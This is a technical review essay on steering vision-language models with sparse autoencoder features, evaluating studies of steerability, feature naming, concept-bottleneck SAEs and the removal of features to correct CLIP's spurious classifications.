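Pach and colleagues acknowledge that some features with a clear visual meaning have no clear steering effect, and that others have too broad an effect. For example, a golden retriever feature can make LLaVA talk about any sort of dog. They suggest that the encoder's features may distinguish concepts more finely than LLaVA's language model can. If so, a more selective feature wouldn't make the steering more precise.

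### One-word answers

Pach and colleagues also ran a simpler test without a language model as a judge. They clamped one feature at a time to 100 and prompted LLaVA with "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They used CLIP to measure the similarity between LLaVA's word and the 16 images that most activated the feature. If steering with the feature works, the word should match those images better than it did before steering.

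They compared the scores with two reference values. Photographs paired with their correct ImageNet class names scored 0.283 on average, and photographs paired with random class names scored 0.185. The last two rows of the table follow from the scores:

| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 1,000 | 10 |
| Images | 1 | 1,000 |
| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
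| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Gain relative to the unsteered score | 22% | 25% |
| Gain relative to the range between the references | 48% | 53% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 22% "within this range", meaning the range from 0.185 to 0.283. That is a slip, and it undersells the result. The 22% comes from dividing the gain on the white image by the unsteered score:

(0.259 − 0.212) / 0.212 = 0.047 / 0.212 ≈ 22%

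Dividing by the width of the range gives more than twice as much:

(0.259 − 0.212) / (0.283 − 0.185) = 0.047 / 0.098 ≈ 48%

The second figure is more meaningful. CLIP similarities between images and words fall in a narrow range well above zero, so a percentage of the raw score depends mostly on where that range starts. On the white image, steering moved the average answer from about a quarter of the way up the range to about three quarters.

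This average is unlikely to be due to chance. The steered scores had a standard deviation of 0.036, so with 1,000 features the standard error of the mean is only about 0.001. Making LLaVA name objects at random would not have produced the result either, since random class names scored below the unsteered answers. But the average does not show how many features worked. The mean could be the same whether most features steer moderately well or some steer very well and others do nothing, and we would need scores for individual features to distinguish these cases.

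The choice of features is another weakness. Pach and colleagues steered the first 1,000 features on the white image and only the first 10 on photographs. The order matters in a Matryoshka SAE because the early features belong to the smallest group. With the paper's default group sizes, this group holds the first 4,096 of the 65,536 features, so both tests (and the pencil feature) drew on the same 6% of the dictionary. Early features tend to be broader. In a smaller Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on photographs of plants and animals, the images that activate a feature were more alike in the last group than in the first, with average similarity scores of 0.24 and 0.06. This could bias the one-word test in either direction. A broad concept is easier to name in one word, but its top images are more varied, so there may be no single word that fits them all.

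The photograph results partly address the concern about blank images, since the steered word fitted the feature just as well on photographs. But the test covered only ten features, so it is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole. The near-identical scores also suggest that a feature value of 100 largely overrides the picture. Someone who wants to add a pencil to a scene would also want LLaVA to keep reporting the rest of the scene, and a one-word answer can't show whether it would.

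Several controls would make the test stronger. The most basic, mentioned earlier, is LLaVA with the SAE inserted and no feature changed. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much any large edit changes the answer. Testing a range of strengths, including values that the feature reaches on real photographs, would show whether 100 is needed. The 100-feature test includes a competing method but none of these controls. It also omits the simplest alternative, which is to write "mention a pencil" in the prompt.

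### Using the answer to name the feature

Pach and colleagues start from a feature whose meaning they think they know and check whether LLaVA's answer matches it. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando and colleagues instead steer a feature of unknown meaning and use the vision-language model's answer as its name.

Ferrando and colleagues feed a white image to the encoder of Gemma 3 or InternVL3 and steer it by adding α times one decoder direction to every token at a chosen layer. The prompt says that the image highlights "a visual or semantic element" and asks for a one-sentence description. Black images and random noise gave similar results. They chose α on a separate set of 500 features, so it works well on average but need not resemble any feature's natural activation.

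Steering takes less compute than using each feature's top images. Finding those images requires running the encoder and the SAE over a large set of images, and the language model then processes five images per feature, or 20,480 visual tokens by the paper's count for Gemma 3. Steering requires no search and uses one blank image of 4,096 tokens.

One drawback is that the prompt presupposes the image contains something to describe. Ferrando and colleagues tested the models without steering. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space, but the 27-billion version, which produced most of the paper's Gemma results, described a stylised bird in flight. This model may therefore give a confident answer even when a feature has no effect, and a description that mentions a bird needs checking against the unsteered one.

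### How good the names are

Ferrando and colleagues scored each description in four ways, all of which measure how well it predicts when the feature activates:

- **Overlap (IoU).** A segmentation model marks the parts of a picture that match the description. The score is the area where these parts and the feature's active patches coincide, divided by the total area that either covers.
- **Synthetic activation.** An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the score is how strongly they activate the feature.
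- **AUROC.** This is the probability that one of those generated pictures activates the feature more than a random ImageNet picture does. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **CLIP score.** CLIP compares the description with the parts of the top images where the feature is active.

A good score means that adding a feature evokes the same concept the feature responds to in photographs, which isn't guaranteed. A poor score could mean that the edit had no effect, that the language model described the effect badly, or that the feature evokes something different from what it detects.

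The table gives the AUROC for names from steering alone, from the top five images, and from a hybrid of the two. One format for the top images masks the inactive patches, and the other highlights the active patches with a heatmap.

| Source of the name | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
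| Top images, masks | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masks | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did clearly better than guessing, but worse than looking at the top images. The gap was smallest in the later layer of Gemma 3, three quarters of the way through the encoder, where steering nearly matched the masked top images. Steering there might work better because fewer layers remain to transform the edit, although names from the top images also improved in that layer. Steering and masked top images had the same overlap score in Gemma 3's middle layer (0.211), while steering scored slightly lower in InternVL3 (0.220 against 0.224).

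The comparison with top images somewhat disadvantages steering. Overlap and the CLIP score both use the photographs that activate the feature most, which is the same kind of evidence that names based on top images come from. The other two scores use generated pictures. However, Ferrando and colleagues took the scoring images from a different set than the naming images, so the top-image names couldn't score higher just by fitting particular pictures.

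### Random and shuffled directions

Ferrando and colleagues ran the control that is missing from the one-word test. For 1,000 features in Gemma 3's middle layer, they replaced the true direction with a random vector of equal length, or with the direction of another, randomly chosen feature. They then scored the resulting description against the original feature:

| Direction added | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
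|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

Pictures drawn from the control descriptions hardly activated the features. This is the best evidence in the study that the names depend on the particular direction added. It also means the bird in the unsteered answer can't explain the average result. If the language model had given a stock description regardless of the edit, true and shuffled directions would have scored the same.

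The controls also show that some of the metrics barely distinguish between methods. A random vector had a CLIP score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 for the true feature and 0.190 for names from masked top images, and the methods differ by only about 0.01 on this metric. Overlap also has a high baseline, presumably because descriptions of common things cover large parts of many pictures. AUROC and synthetic activation are more informative here.

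### A larger language model gives better names

Ferrando and colleagues tested Gemma 3 language models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, keeping the encoder and the edit the same. AUROC and synthetic activation rose with each increase in size, and the other two metrics also trended upward.

So part of a feature's apparent failure to steer comes from the language model failing to describe the change. The golden retriever feature that yields any kind of dog in LLaVA might do better with a stronger language model, which fits Pach and colleagues' own explanation. A blank-image score therefore describes a feature together with a particular language model, and low scores with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 2023 may understate what the edits do. But the authors' expectation that the names will keep improving as language models grow rests on only three sizes of one model family, and the largest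 was the one that made up a bird.

### Backgrounds mistaken for animals

Unlike a collection of photographs, a blank image contains nothing that could accompany the concept by accident. This matters for the background features described earlier, which often got animal names from their top images.

Gemma 3 and InternVL3 had similar numbers of such errors. Ferrando and colleagues again took the 300 features for which steering and top images differed most in overlap, and counted those that steering described as a background and the top-image method described as an animal. There were 125 with heatmaps and 23 with masks. The paper gives the heatmap count as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%.

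Steering scores zero in this count by definition, because the count includes only features that steering described as backgrounds. If steering mistakenly described an animal feature as a background, the error would be counted against the other method. Manual inspection of the 300 features supports the paper's interpretation, as steering's background descriptions were often accurate.

Steering also revealed features that are hard to recognise from examples, such as textures and repeating patterns. One feature in Gemma 3's encoder was described as a blurred background that creates a sense of depth, and another as converging lines in perspective. Earlier work had reported depth and perspective features as unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues call their finding anecdotal, and two plausible descriptions don't establish that the features encode depth.

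### Combining both kinds of evidence

The two methods make different mistakes, so agreement between them is evidence that a description is right. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the two descriptions of each feature were, and kept only features above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the descriptions from top images scored better on every measure except Gemma 3's CLIP score. Someone who already has a list of descriptions could use steering to decide which to trust.

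The hybrid method shows the language model the five top images and adds the feature's direction to them while the encoder processes them. This strengthens the concept the images share, which should help the language model pick it out. In Gemma 3's middle layer, the hybrid method raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.838 and synthetic activation from 0.364 to 0.505 with heatmaps, with about the same amount of computation as using the top images alone. Searching more photographs helped less, with diminishing returns beyond about 15,000.

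In Gemma 3's later layer, steering on a white image had the highest overlap, at 0.204 compared with 0.196 for the better version of the hybrid, although the paper presents the hybrid as the best method on every metric, model and layer. The hybrid also kept most of the confusion between backgrounds and animals. With heatmaps, the number of affected features in Gemma 3 fell only from 125 to 116, and with masks from 23 to 12. Covering the irrelevant parts of the photographs therefore helped far more than adding the feature.

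Finally, Ferrando and colleagues chose the best description for each feature in Gemma 3's middle layer by a vote across the four metrics. The hybrid won most often. Steering alone won about as often as top images alone, even though its average scores were lower, so the blank image gives the better name for many features. They then discarded every feature whose winning description had an overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 live features remained. For the other third, roughly, even the best available name predicted the feature's activity poorly.

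## How many features can steer a model

Two studies have tested thousands of CLIP features rather than hand-picked examples. Joseph and colleagues found that about 11% of features could steer CLIP's choice of words. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that about 44% could steer LLaVA, or 73% with a different cut-off. Much of the gap comes from their different definitions of steering. Joseph's team tested whether a feature concentrates CLIP's probability on a few words, regardless of which words they are, while Kulkarni's team tested whether LLaVA's answer resembles the feature's name.

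### Concentrating probability on a few words

Joseph and colleagues based their survey of CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same 5,000-word test that they used to name features, with every feature set to 150. Their steerability score squares the change in each word's probability, adds up the squares, and averages the sum over images:

S = average over images of Σ (P_after(word) − P_before(word))²

Squaring rewards concentration. Suppose that CLIP at first spreads its probability so thinly that each word has almost none. The score then depends only on where the edit moves the probability:

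| After the edit | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All probability on "dragon" | 1² | 1.00 |
| Half on "dragon", the rest spread thinly | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| Equal shares for 4 words | 4 × 0.25² | 0.25 |
| Equal shares for 10 words | 10 × 0.1² | 0.10 |
| Equal shares for 100 words | 100 × 0.01² | 0.01 |

A feature counts as steerable if it scores above 0.10. It can pass by dividing the probability among fewer than ten words, or by giving one word about a third and scattering the rest. Decreases in probability also raise the score. If CLIP had given "dog" a probability of 0.4, reducing that to zero would add 0.16, so a feature could pass by removing a confident prediction without promoting any particular word.

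Of 12,000 features sampled from the 49,152 in the SAE for layer 11, 1,322 passed. About 100 of them, less than 1% of the sample, sent nearly all the probability to a single word, as the "dragon" feature did. Many other features did very little or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such a feature may not matter to CLIP's output, may work only in combination with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. For instance, one feature raised the probability of "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor" together, without any one word dominating.

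Layer 11 is the last of this encoder's twelve layers, which are numbered from 0. If the SAE reads the residual stream after that layer, no attention step remains to carry an edit from the patch tokens to the CLS token, so the whole effect must come from setting the feature on the CLS token itself, which these SAEs also process. With an edit this strong, the survey would measure little more than which words lie closest to each decoder direction in CLIP's shared space, and steering LLaVA is harder than that.

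### Features compared with neurons

SAE features are no more likely to be steerable than CLIP's own neurons. In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of each passed the threshold for steerability. But the SAE is much larger, so it has more steerable features in total, about 5,400 (11% of 49,152) compared with about 115 neurons (15% of 768).

The same applies to the range of words. Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of the features (about 12,000) and a quarter of the neurons (192) in layer 11. The features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%) and the neurons to about 50 (1%), which is one word for every 22 features tested and one for every four neurons. The larger total matters more to a user who wants a particular concept. But the comparison is weak evidence that SAE features are better directions than neurons, since 12,000 random directions might also reach more words than 192 neurons.

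### High scores for unrelated words

The steerability score does not account for what the words mean. In an example from Joseph and colleagues, a feature that gives half the probability to "carrot" and half to "organization" scores 0.5, as would one that splits it between two names for the same animal. They also show two features with similar scores but different behaviour. One raises the probability of "tree" and closely related words, while the other, "apache", spreads probability over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words connected with helicopters.

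They propose a second measure to deal with this, which weights each word's distance from the average word embedding μ by the probability the word receives:

D = Σ P(word) · ‖word − μ‖

The idea is that the embeddings of related words lie closer together than those of unrelated words. The paper's justification assumes that the embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius one, so their mean μ is close to zero. But every word is then at a distance of about 1 from μ, and D is about 1 for every feature, including the one for carrots and organizations. Averaging the promoted words' embeddings first and then measuring the length of the result would work better. Two perpendicular embeddings average to a vector of length 0.71, and two nearly identical ones to a vector of length close to 1. The paper reports that D correlates with how coherent the features looked on inspection. If so, the correlation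 must come from the uneven spacing of real word embeddings.

### Matching LLaVA's answer to a name

Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem by naming every feature before steering it. They train the same kind of Matryoshka SAE as Pach and colleagues, with 65,536 features, and name the features with an existing tool called CLIP-Dissect. The tool runs a large set of images through CLIP, records how well each image matches each word on a list, and compares these scores with the feature's activations on the same images. The word whose scores follow the activations most closely becomes the feature's name, and the closeness of the match is its interpretability score. For this survey, they use a list called Broden, which has 1,197 names of objects and visual attributes.

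Steerability is measured by repeating the one-word test on a white image, but with a sentence-embedding model scoring how similar LLaVA's answer is to the feature's name. A feature can therefore score low because of its name rather than its effect. When a feature named "prey animal" made LLaVA answer "fish", or one named "stone circle" made it answer "circle", the edit had arguably worked. A feature named "toiletries" that produced "strawberry" is a clearer failure, although that name could also be wrong.

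The survey divides the features into four groups by whether each score is above or below a cut-off. The table gives each group's percentage of the features. LLaVA-MORE combines the DINOv2 encoder with the language model Gemma 2, and UnCLIP generates an image from a CLIP encoding.

| Group | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5, raw-neuron cut-off | LLaVA-MORE | UnCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.84 | 29.14 | 19.82 | 11.88 |
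| Interpretable only | 19.87 | 9.58 | 23.35 | 14.53 |
| Steerable only | 25.03 | 43.42 | 23.75 | 42.76 |
| Neither | 36.26 | 17.86 | 33.07 | 30.84 |
| All steerable features | 43.87 | 72.56 | 43.57 | 54.64 |

The paper concludes from the 18.84% figure that most SAE features are of little use for explanation or control. However, a large "low" group is partly a product of the method. Except in the second column, the cut-offs are the features' own average scores, so some features must fall below them however good the dictionary is. If the two scores were independent and symmetrically distributed, each group would hold a quarter of the features.

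In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues lower the steerability cut-off to 0.173, the average score of CLIP's own neurons in the same layer. The SAE features average 0.232. This raises the share of steerable features from about 44% to 73%, and the share that are both steerable and interpretable to 29%. They reasonably call 29% still low, but the interpretability cut-off is still an average, so only about 39% of features could have met both cut-offs.

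Passing the raw-neuron cut-off doesn't show that steering worked either, because a feature can beat the average neuron without making LLaVA name the right thing. The similarity between the unsteered answer and each name would be a useful baseline, since two unrelated words rarely have a similarity of exactly zero.

### Why the percentages differ

| | Joseph and colleagues | Kulkarni and colleagues |
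|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 12,000 | 65,536 |
| Model steered | CLIP ViT-B/32 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| Output | Probabilities of 5,000 words | One word |
| Sign of success | Probability gathers on a few words | Answer resembles the feature's name |
| Cut-off | Score of 0.10 | Average feature, or average neuron |
| Steerable | 11% | 44% or 73% |

The same feature could easily pass one test and fail the other. A feature that promotes fifty dog breeds equally would score only 0.02 in the CLIP survey, but LLaVA might output "dog" and match the feature's name perfectly. A feature that promotes only "carrot" and "organization" would score well in the CLIP survey, but its score in LLaVA would depend on the feature's name and which word LLaVA produced.

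The number of features that can steer a model also depends on the range of strengths tested. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which a feature raised a language model's rate of refusing harmful requests by ten percentage points. They tried coefficients up to 20 on features they had already selected for their connection with such requests. All 300 features reached the target in Llama-3.1-8B, but 46 of 100 did not in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B. Those 46 could still affect the model, since a strongly negative coefficient reduced refusals, but they would have needed a coefficient above 20 to reach the target.

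Khan and colleagues also found that features whose decoder directions lie close to many others tend to need smaller steering coefficients. The rank correlation was strongest, at −0.55, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. They explain that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote the same behaviour. Some of the effect of an easily steered feature may therefore come from nearby features, and the edit may be less specific than it appears. The study did not measure side effects, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for image encoders.

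### Interpretable features often fail to steer

Interpretability is a poor predictor of whether a feature will steer a model. In the LLaVA-1.5 survey, 49% of the interpretable features had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2, the figures were 46% and 42%. In UnCLIP, a smaller share of the interpretable features was above average, 45% compared with 58% of the others.

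In LLaVA, the method should have produced some association by itself, because both scores depend on the name CLIP-Dissect gives the feature. A poor name lowers the interpretability score and also makes LLaVA's answer less likely to match. The true connection may therefore be even weaker than these figures suggest. But one single-word answer on one blank image is a noisy measurement, and noise hides associations. The survey can't separate the two effects.

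Studies of language models have found a similar gap. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of the Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how far the words that activate a feature agree with the words its decoder direction points to, and the output score measures how much steering makes those words more likely. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. One early feature activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a phrase.

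This distinction helps in choosing features. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average result on a steering benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement they report, which is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published for SAEs.

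*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) examines the same question for whole SAEs instead of single features. Across SAEs for language models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and weakened or reversed as more features became active.

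### Which words the dictionary covers

Kulkarni and colleagues also asked how many words from a list become the name of at least one feature:

| Word list | Words | Words used as names | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96% |
| VLG-CBM (ImageNet concepts) | 4,729 | 3,445 | 73% |
| DECIDER (ImageNet concepts) | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55% |
| Common English words, short list | 3,000 | 1,857 | 62% |
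| Common English words, long list | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28% |

They conclude that the SAE fails to represent 27 to 45% of ImageNet-related concepts, even though its training images came from ImageNet. The count doesn't establish this, because each feature gets exactly one name. If "couch" is always a worse match than "sofa", it counts as missing even if the SAE represents the concept. Longer word lists contain more near-synonyms, and lists of common English words also contain many that no picture could show. As the lists grow, the share of words assigned to features falls, but the number assigned rises.

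The count can also be too high, because every feature gets the best available name, even when the match is poor. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that larger dictionaries match human annotations better partly because they offer more candidates. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Enlarging the dictionary could make the matched features respond less reliably to the change. Moderate sizes gave the best balance, so the 65,536-feature dictionaries common in steering work may not be ideal.

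Still, the features are clearly concentrated on a minority of words. Naming each of the 65,536 features at random from the list of 20,000 words would have used about 96% of the list. A user therefore can't count on finding a feature for a particular concept. This agrees with the CLIP survey, where a quarter of the dictionary covered only 11% of the vocabulary.

### Dead features and the type of autoencoder

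The number of usable features also depends on the type of SAE. Kulkarni and colleagues trained three types of the same size:

| Type | Dead features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 52,965 | 0.162 | 0.241 |
| Batch top-k | 56,899 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Matryoshka | 4 | 0.154 | 0.203 |

A batch top-k SAE applies its limit on active features to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. The top-k and batch top-k SAEs have higher averages than the Matryoshka SAE, but more than 80% of their features never activate. A feature that never activates has no images to base a name on, so the averages probably cover only the features that do activate. That would be about 12,600 features for the top-k SAE and 8,600 for the batch top-k SAE, compared with nearly all 65,536 for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE may well have more good features in total,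 despite its lower average.

### Replacing weak features with chosen concepts

To fill the gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues combine the SAE with a concept bottleneck, a layer in which every unit stands for a word that a person has chosen. They call the result a CB-SAE and build it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary SAE and give each feature an interpretability score and a steerability score.
2. They add the two scores, keep the 30,000 features with the highest totals, and delete the other 35,536. The remaining SAE weights stay frozen from then on.
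3. They take a list of wanted concepts, remove those that already have a feature, and create one new unit for each of the rest. For the VLG-CBM list this gives about 2,170 units.
4. They train the new units on three objectives in turn.

The new units have their own encoder matrix E and decoder matrix C. With D′ and f′ for what is left of the SAE, the reconstruction is

x̂ = D′f′(x) + C·top5(E(x − b)) + b

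where top5 keeps only the five strongest concepts. The reconstruction objective trains E and C to make x̂ close to x, which compensates for the deleted features. The interpretability objective trains E to agree with a smaller CLIP model's judgement of how well each concept fits the image, so nobody has to label images by hand.

The steerability objective, a cyclic loss, trains only C. It passes x̂ back through the concept encoder and compares the resulting concept scores with the same CLIP judgements. This encourages the decoder to represent a concept in a form that the encoder can recover, which an ordinary SAE doesn't guarantee. Training uses neither steering edits nor LLaVA, so any improvement in LLaVA's answers is indirect.

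### Where the gains come from

The paper reports that CB-SAE improves interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average over three models. The steerability figure is too high because of an arithmetic error. LLaVA-MORE's steerability scores rose by 7.3% in one test and 6.8% in the other, an average of 7.0%, but the paper uses the sum, which it gives as 14.0%. With the average, the steerability gains are 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 7.0% for LLaVA-MORE and 2.1% for UnCLIP, or 12.2% overall.

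Scoring each kind of unit in LLaVA-1.5 separately shows where the largest gain comes from. These scores use names from the VLG-CBM list, which may be why the original SAE averages 0.203 here rather than 0.232.

| Units | Number (approx.) | Interpretability | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 65,500 | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 35,500 | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 30,000 | 0.238 | 0.252 |
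| New concept units | 2,170 | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 32,170 | 0.244 | 0.250 |

The rise in average steerability from 0.203 to 0.250 comes entirely from deleting low-scoring features, which doesn't make any individual feature more steerable. The kept features alone average 0.252, and adding the concept units lowers this slightly. The white-image test was also used to choose which features to keep, so any that scored well by luck raise the final average too.

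The method adds about 2,170 units for concepts that the user asked for. They steer somewhat better than the average feature of the original SAE, although these concepts are presumably harder, since the SAE had no features for them after pruning. Pruning caused some of these gaps. The original SAE covered 3,445 words on this list, but the size of the new layer implies that the kept features cover only about 2,560. Some of the new units fail outright, such as a "canine" unit that made LLaVA answer "computer".

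The ablations fit this reading. The cyclic loss improved steerability by 2.9%. A version without an SAE, with concept units for the whole list, scored 0.232 on the white image, compared with 0.250 for CB-SAE and 0.203 for the original SAE. Someone who needs only a fixed list of concepts would therefore lose little by leaving out the SAE.

The paper reports that the top-k version of CB-SAE has no dead units, which is hard to explain because its 30,000 frozen features come from an SAE with only 12,571 live ones. Deleting strongly activating features can let a dead one into the top k, but it would have to revive more than 17,000 of them.

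### Accuracy after pruning

Kulkarni and colleagues checked how much the pruned SAE distorts ordinary images by classifying ImageNet photographs from the reconstructions:

| Features selected by | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Steerability (white image) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (original SAE) | 74.07 | 0.203 |
| Interpretability | 73.39 | 0.220 |
| Steerability | 70.99 | 0.269 |
| Both | 73.78 | 0.250 |

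Selecting features by both criteria lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points. Selecting for steerability alone gave the best steering score but lowered accuracy by 3.08 points. The most steerable features evidently differ from those that preserve the most information about photographs.

Zeroing a feature that is neither interpretable nor steerable increased the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as zeroing one that is both, even though the paper describes the first group as largely inactive. Features in that group may represent broad properties of an image that no single word on the list describes, so deleting them based on their names is risky, and the new concept layer has to make up for what they contributed.

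### The same concept in an image generator

A feature's steerability score also depends on the model that receives the edited encoding. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 1,329 concept units that exist in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions of CB-SAE. The correlation between the two versions' scores was 0.06, so how well a concept steers LLaVA barely predicts how well it steers UnCLIP.

They infer that steerability depends largely on the downstream model or task, but the two systems also use different CLIP models, layers and numbers of tokens, and each has its own separately trained CB-SAE. They are also scored differently. The LLaVA score compares a word with the concept's name, while the UnCLIP score compares the generated picture with the 16 images that most activate the unit. Connecting one encoder and one SAE to two language models would be a cleaner test. Ferrando and colleagues did something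 close to this when they varied the size of Gemma 3's language model and got better descriptions from the larger models.

### From blank images to photographs

Kulkarni and colleagues computed the CB-SAE steering scores without photographs, using a white image in one test and no image in the other. The second, the "unit vector" test, sets the chosen feature to 50 and every other feature to zero. In both tests, almost nothing competes with the chosen feature. The CLIP survey averaged over images, but at a steering strength that largely overrides them.

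There is some evidence that a concept is harder to steer when it competes with many others, as it would in a busy photograph. Kulkarni and colleagues found that steerability fell when they allowed more than about 30 concept units to be active at once, and they suggest that this competition was the cause.

So neither survey shows that features with better scores give better control on real images. A direct test would compare the results of steering high-scoring and low-scoring features on the same photographs. The scores also don't indicate which features to remove to suppress a concept. When Joseph and colleagues removed features to correct CLIP's classifications, they chose them by how much more active they were on images with the unwanted attribute, not by steerability score.

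## Removing features to correct a classifier

Removing a feature tests whether CLIP relies on it to recognise things in photographs, which can't be tested on a blank image. If CLIP classifies a person's gender partly by hair colour, or an object by a word on a sticky note, removing the responsible features should also correct some of its mistakes.

### Features that CLIP needs to recognise a class

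Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, tested whether CLIP depends on the features typical of each ImageNet class. They trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 features, near the end of CLIP ViT-B/16. For each class, they listed the features most often active on its training images, then set those features to zero when classifying images of that class.

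Ordinary CLIP scored 68.25%, and CLIP with the SAE inserted and every feature left on scored 64.82%. Removing the top features of an image's own class lowered accuracy sharply, while removing random features made little difference. Random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given token, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. The same study also tried a better control, removing features that are often active across all classes, and this had little effect too. So CLIP needs the class-specific features, at least as a group.

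Removing every feature reduced accuracy to chance (0.1%), but this result is less informative because the SAE then outputs the same vector for every image.

This method can't correct a classifier, because choosing which features to remove requires knowing the right answer. Lim and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the top features of the true class. The same problem is worse there, because rebuilding each image from features typical of its class partly reveals the answer.

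They also compared CLIP with MaPLe, a version of CLIP with extra trained tokens. On half of the classes in a flower dataset, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.32% to 88.07%, although the most active features for each class were almost the same in both models. A feature can therefore be active without CLIP using it well, so activity alone does not predict the effect of removing it.

### Choosing features by comparing two groups of images

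To correct CLIP without knowing the answer, Joseph and colleagues removed features linked to an attribute that should not affect the classification. They split the training images by whether the attribute A is present, and selected every feature j for which

mean of fⱼ with A > mean of fⱼ without A + τ

The method then sets all the selected features to zero in one layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. This removes many features when the threshold τ is low and few or none when it is high.

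They tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images. Under their strict rule, they chose the threshold that did best on both overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized accuracy in the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%.

The procedure needs labels for the unwanted attribute and for the groups, and the same labels would be enough to compute a dense direction.

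The rule can also select the wrong features. In a dataset where blond hair is more common among women, features for women's faces will also be more active on images of blond people, and removing those features would damage the gender classifier. Only the threshold search protects against this.

### Hair colour and gender

The CelebA task is to classify photos of celebrities as male or female, with blond hair as the misleading attribute. Gender and hair colour together define four groups. CLIP classified 92.78% of all test images correctly, but only 77.78% in the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for the best layer in each case:

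| Units set to zero | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 77.78 |
| Selected features, best of five SAEs | 81.11 | 86.67 |
| Selected features, L1-trained SAE only | 80.56 | 86.67 |
| Random features, best of five SAEs | 77.78 | 78.89 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 |

These gains probably amount to very few photographs. The paper does not give the size of the worst group, but all the percentages for that group fit 180 images. If so, correct answers rose from 140 to 146 under the strict rule and to 156 under the relaxed one. The overall percentages fit 720 images, of which CLIP classified 668 correctly before the edit and 682 after the best edit under the relaxed rule. If the same group remained the worst, it gained 16 correct answers while the other groups together lost two.

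A gain of six images is weak evidence, especially since it is the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE. The main table reports only the best SAE for each layer. The full results are more convincing because, under the strict rule, 40 of the 58 combinations improved accuracy on the worst group and none reduced it. Removing random features never changed that accuracy. The 58 tests all use the same photographs, so they are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

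Neurons are a harder control to beat because they are active on every image. Five SAEs were tried at each layer but only one set of neurons, so the fairest comparison is with a single SAE. Removing features from the L1-trained SAE beat removing neurons by about three images under the strict rule and about 11 under the relaxed rule, which lets other groups lose accuracy. The advantage is therefore clear only under the relaxed rule.

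### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. CLIP has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background often misleads it. CLIP's accuracy was 68.81% overall but only 22.43% in the worst group.

Removing background features raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst group to 24.61% under the strict rule and 36.6% under the relaxed one. These percentages are consistent with a group of 642 images, of which CLIP classified 144 correctly before the edit, 158 after it under the strict rule, and 235 after it under the relaxed rule. The relaxed rule's gain is too large to dismiss as noise, but it still leaves CLIP well below the 50% expected from guessing.

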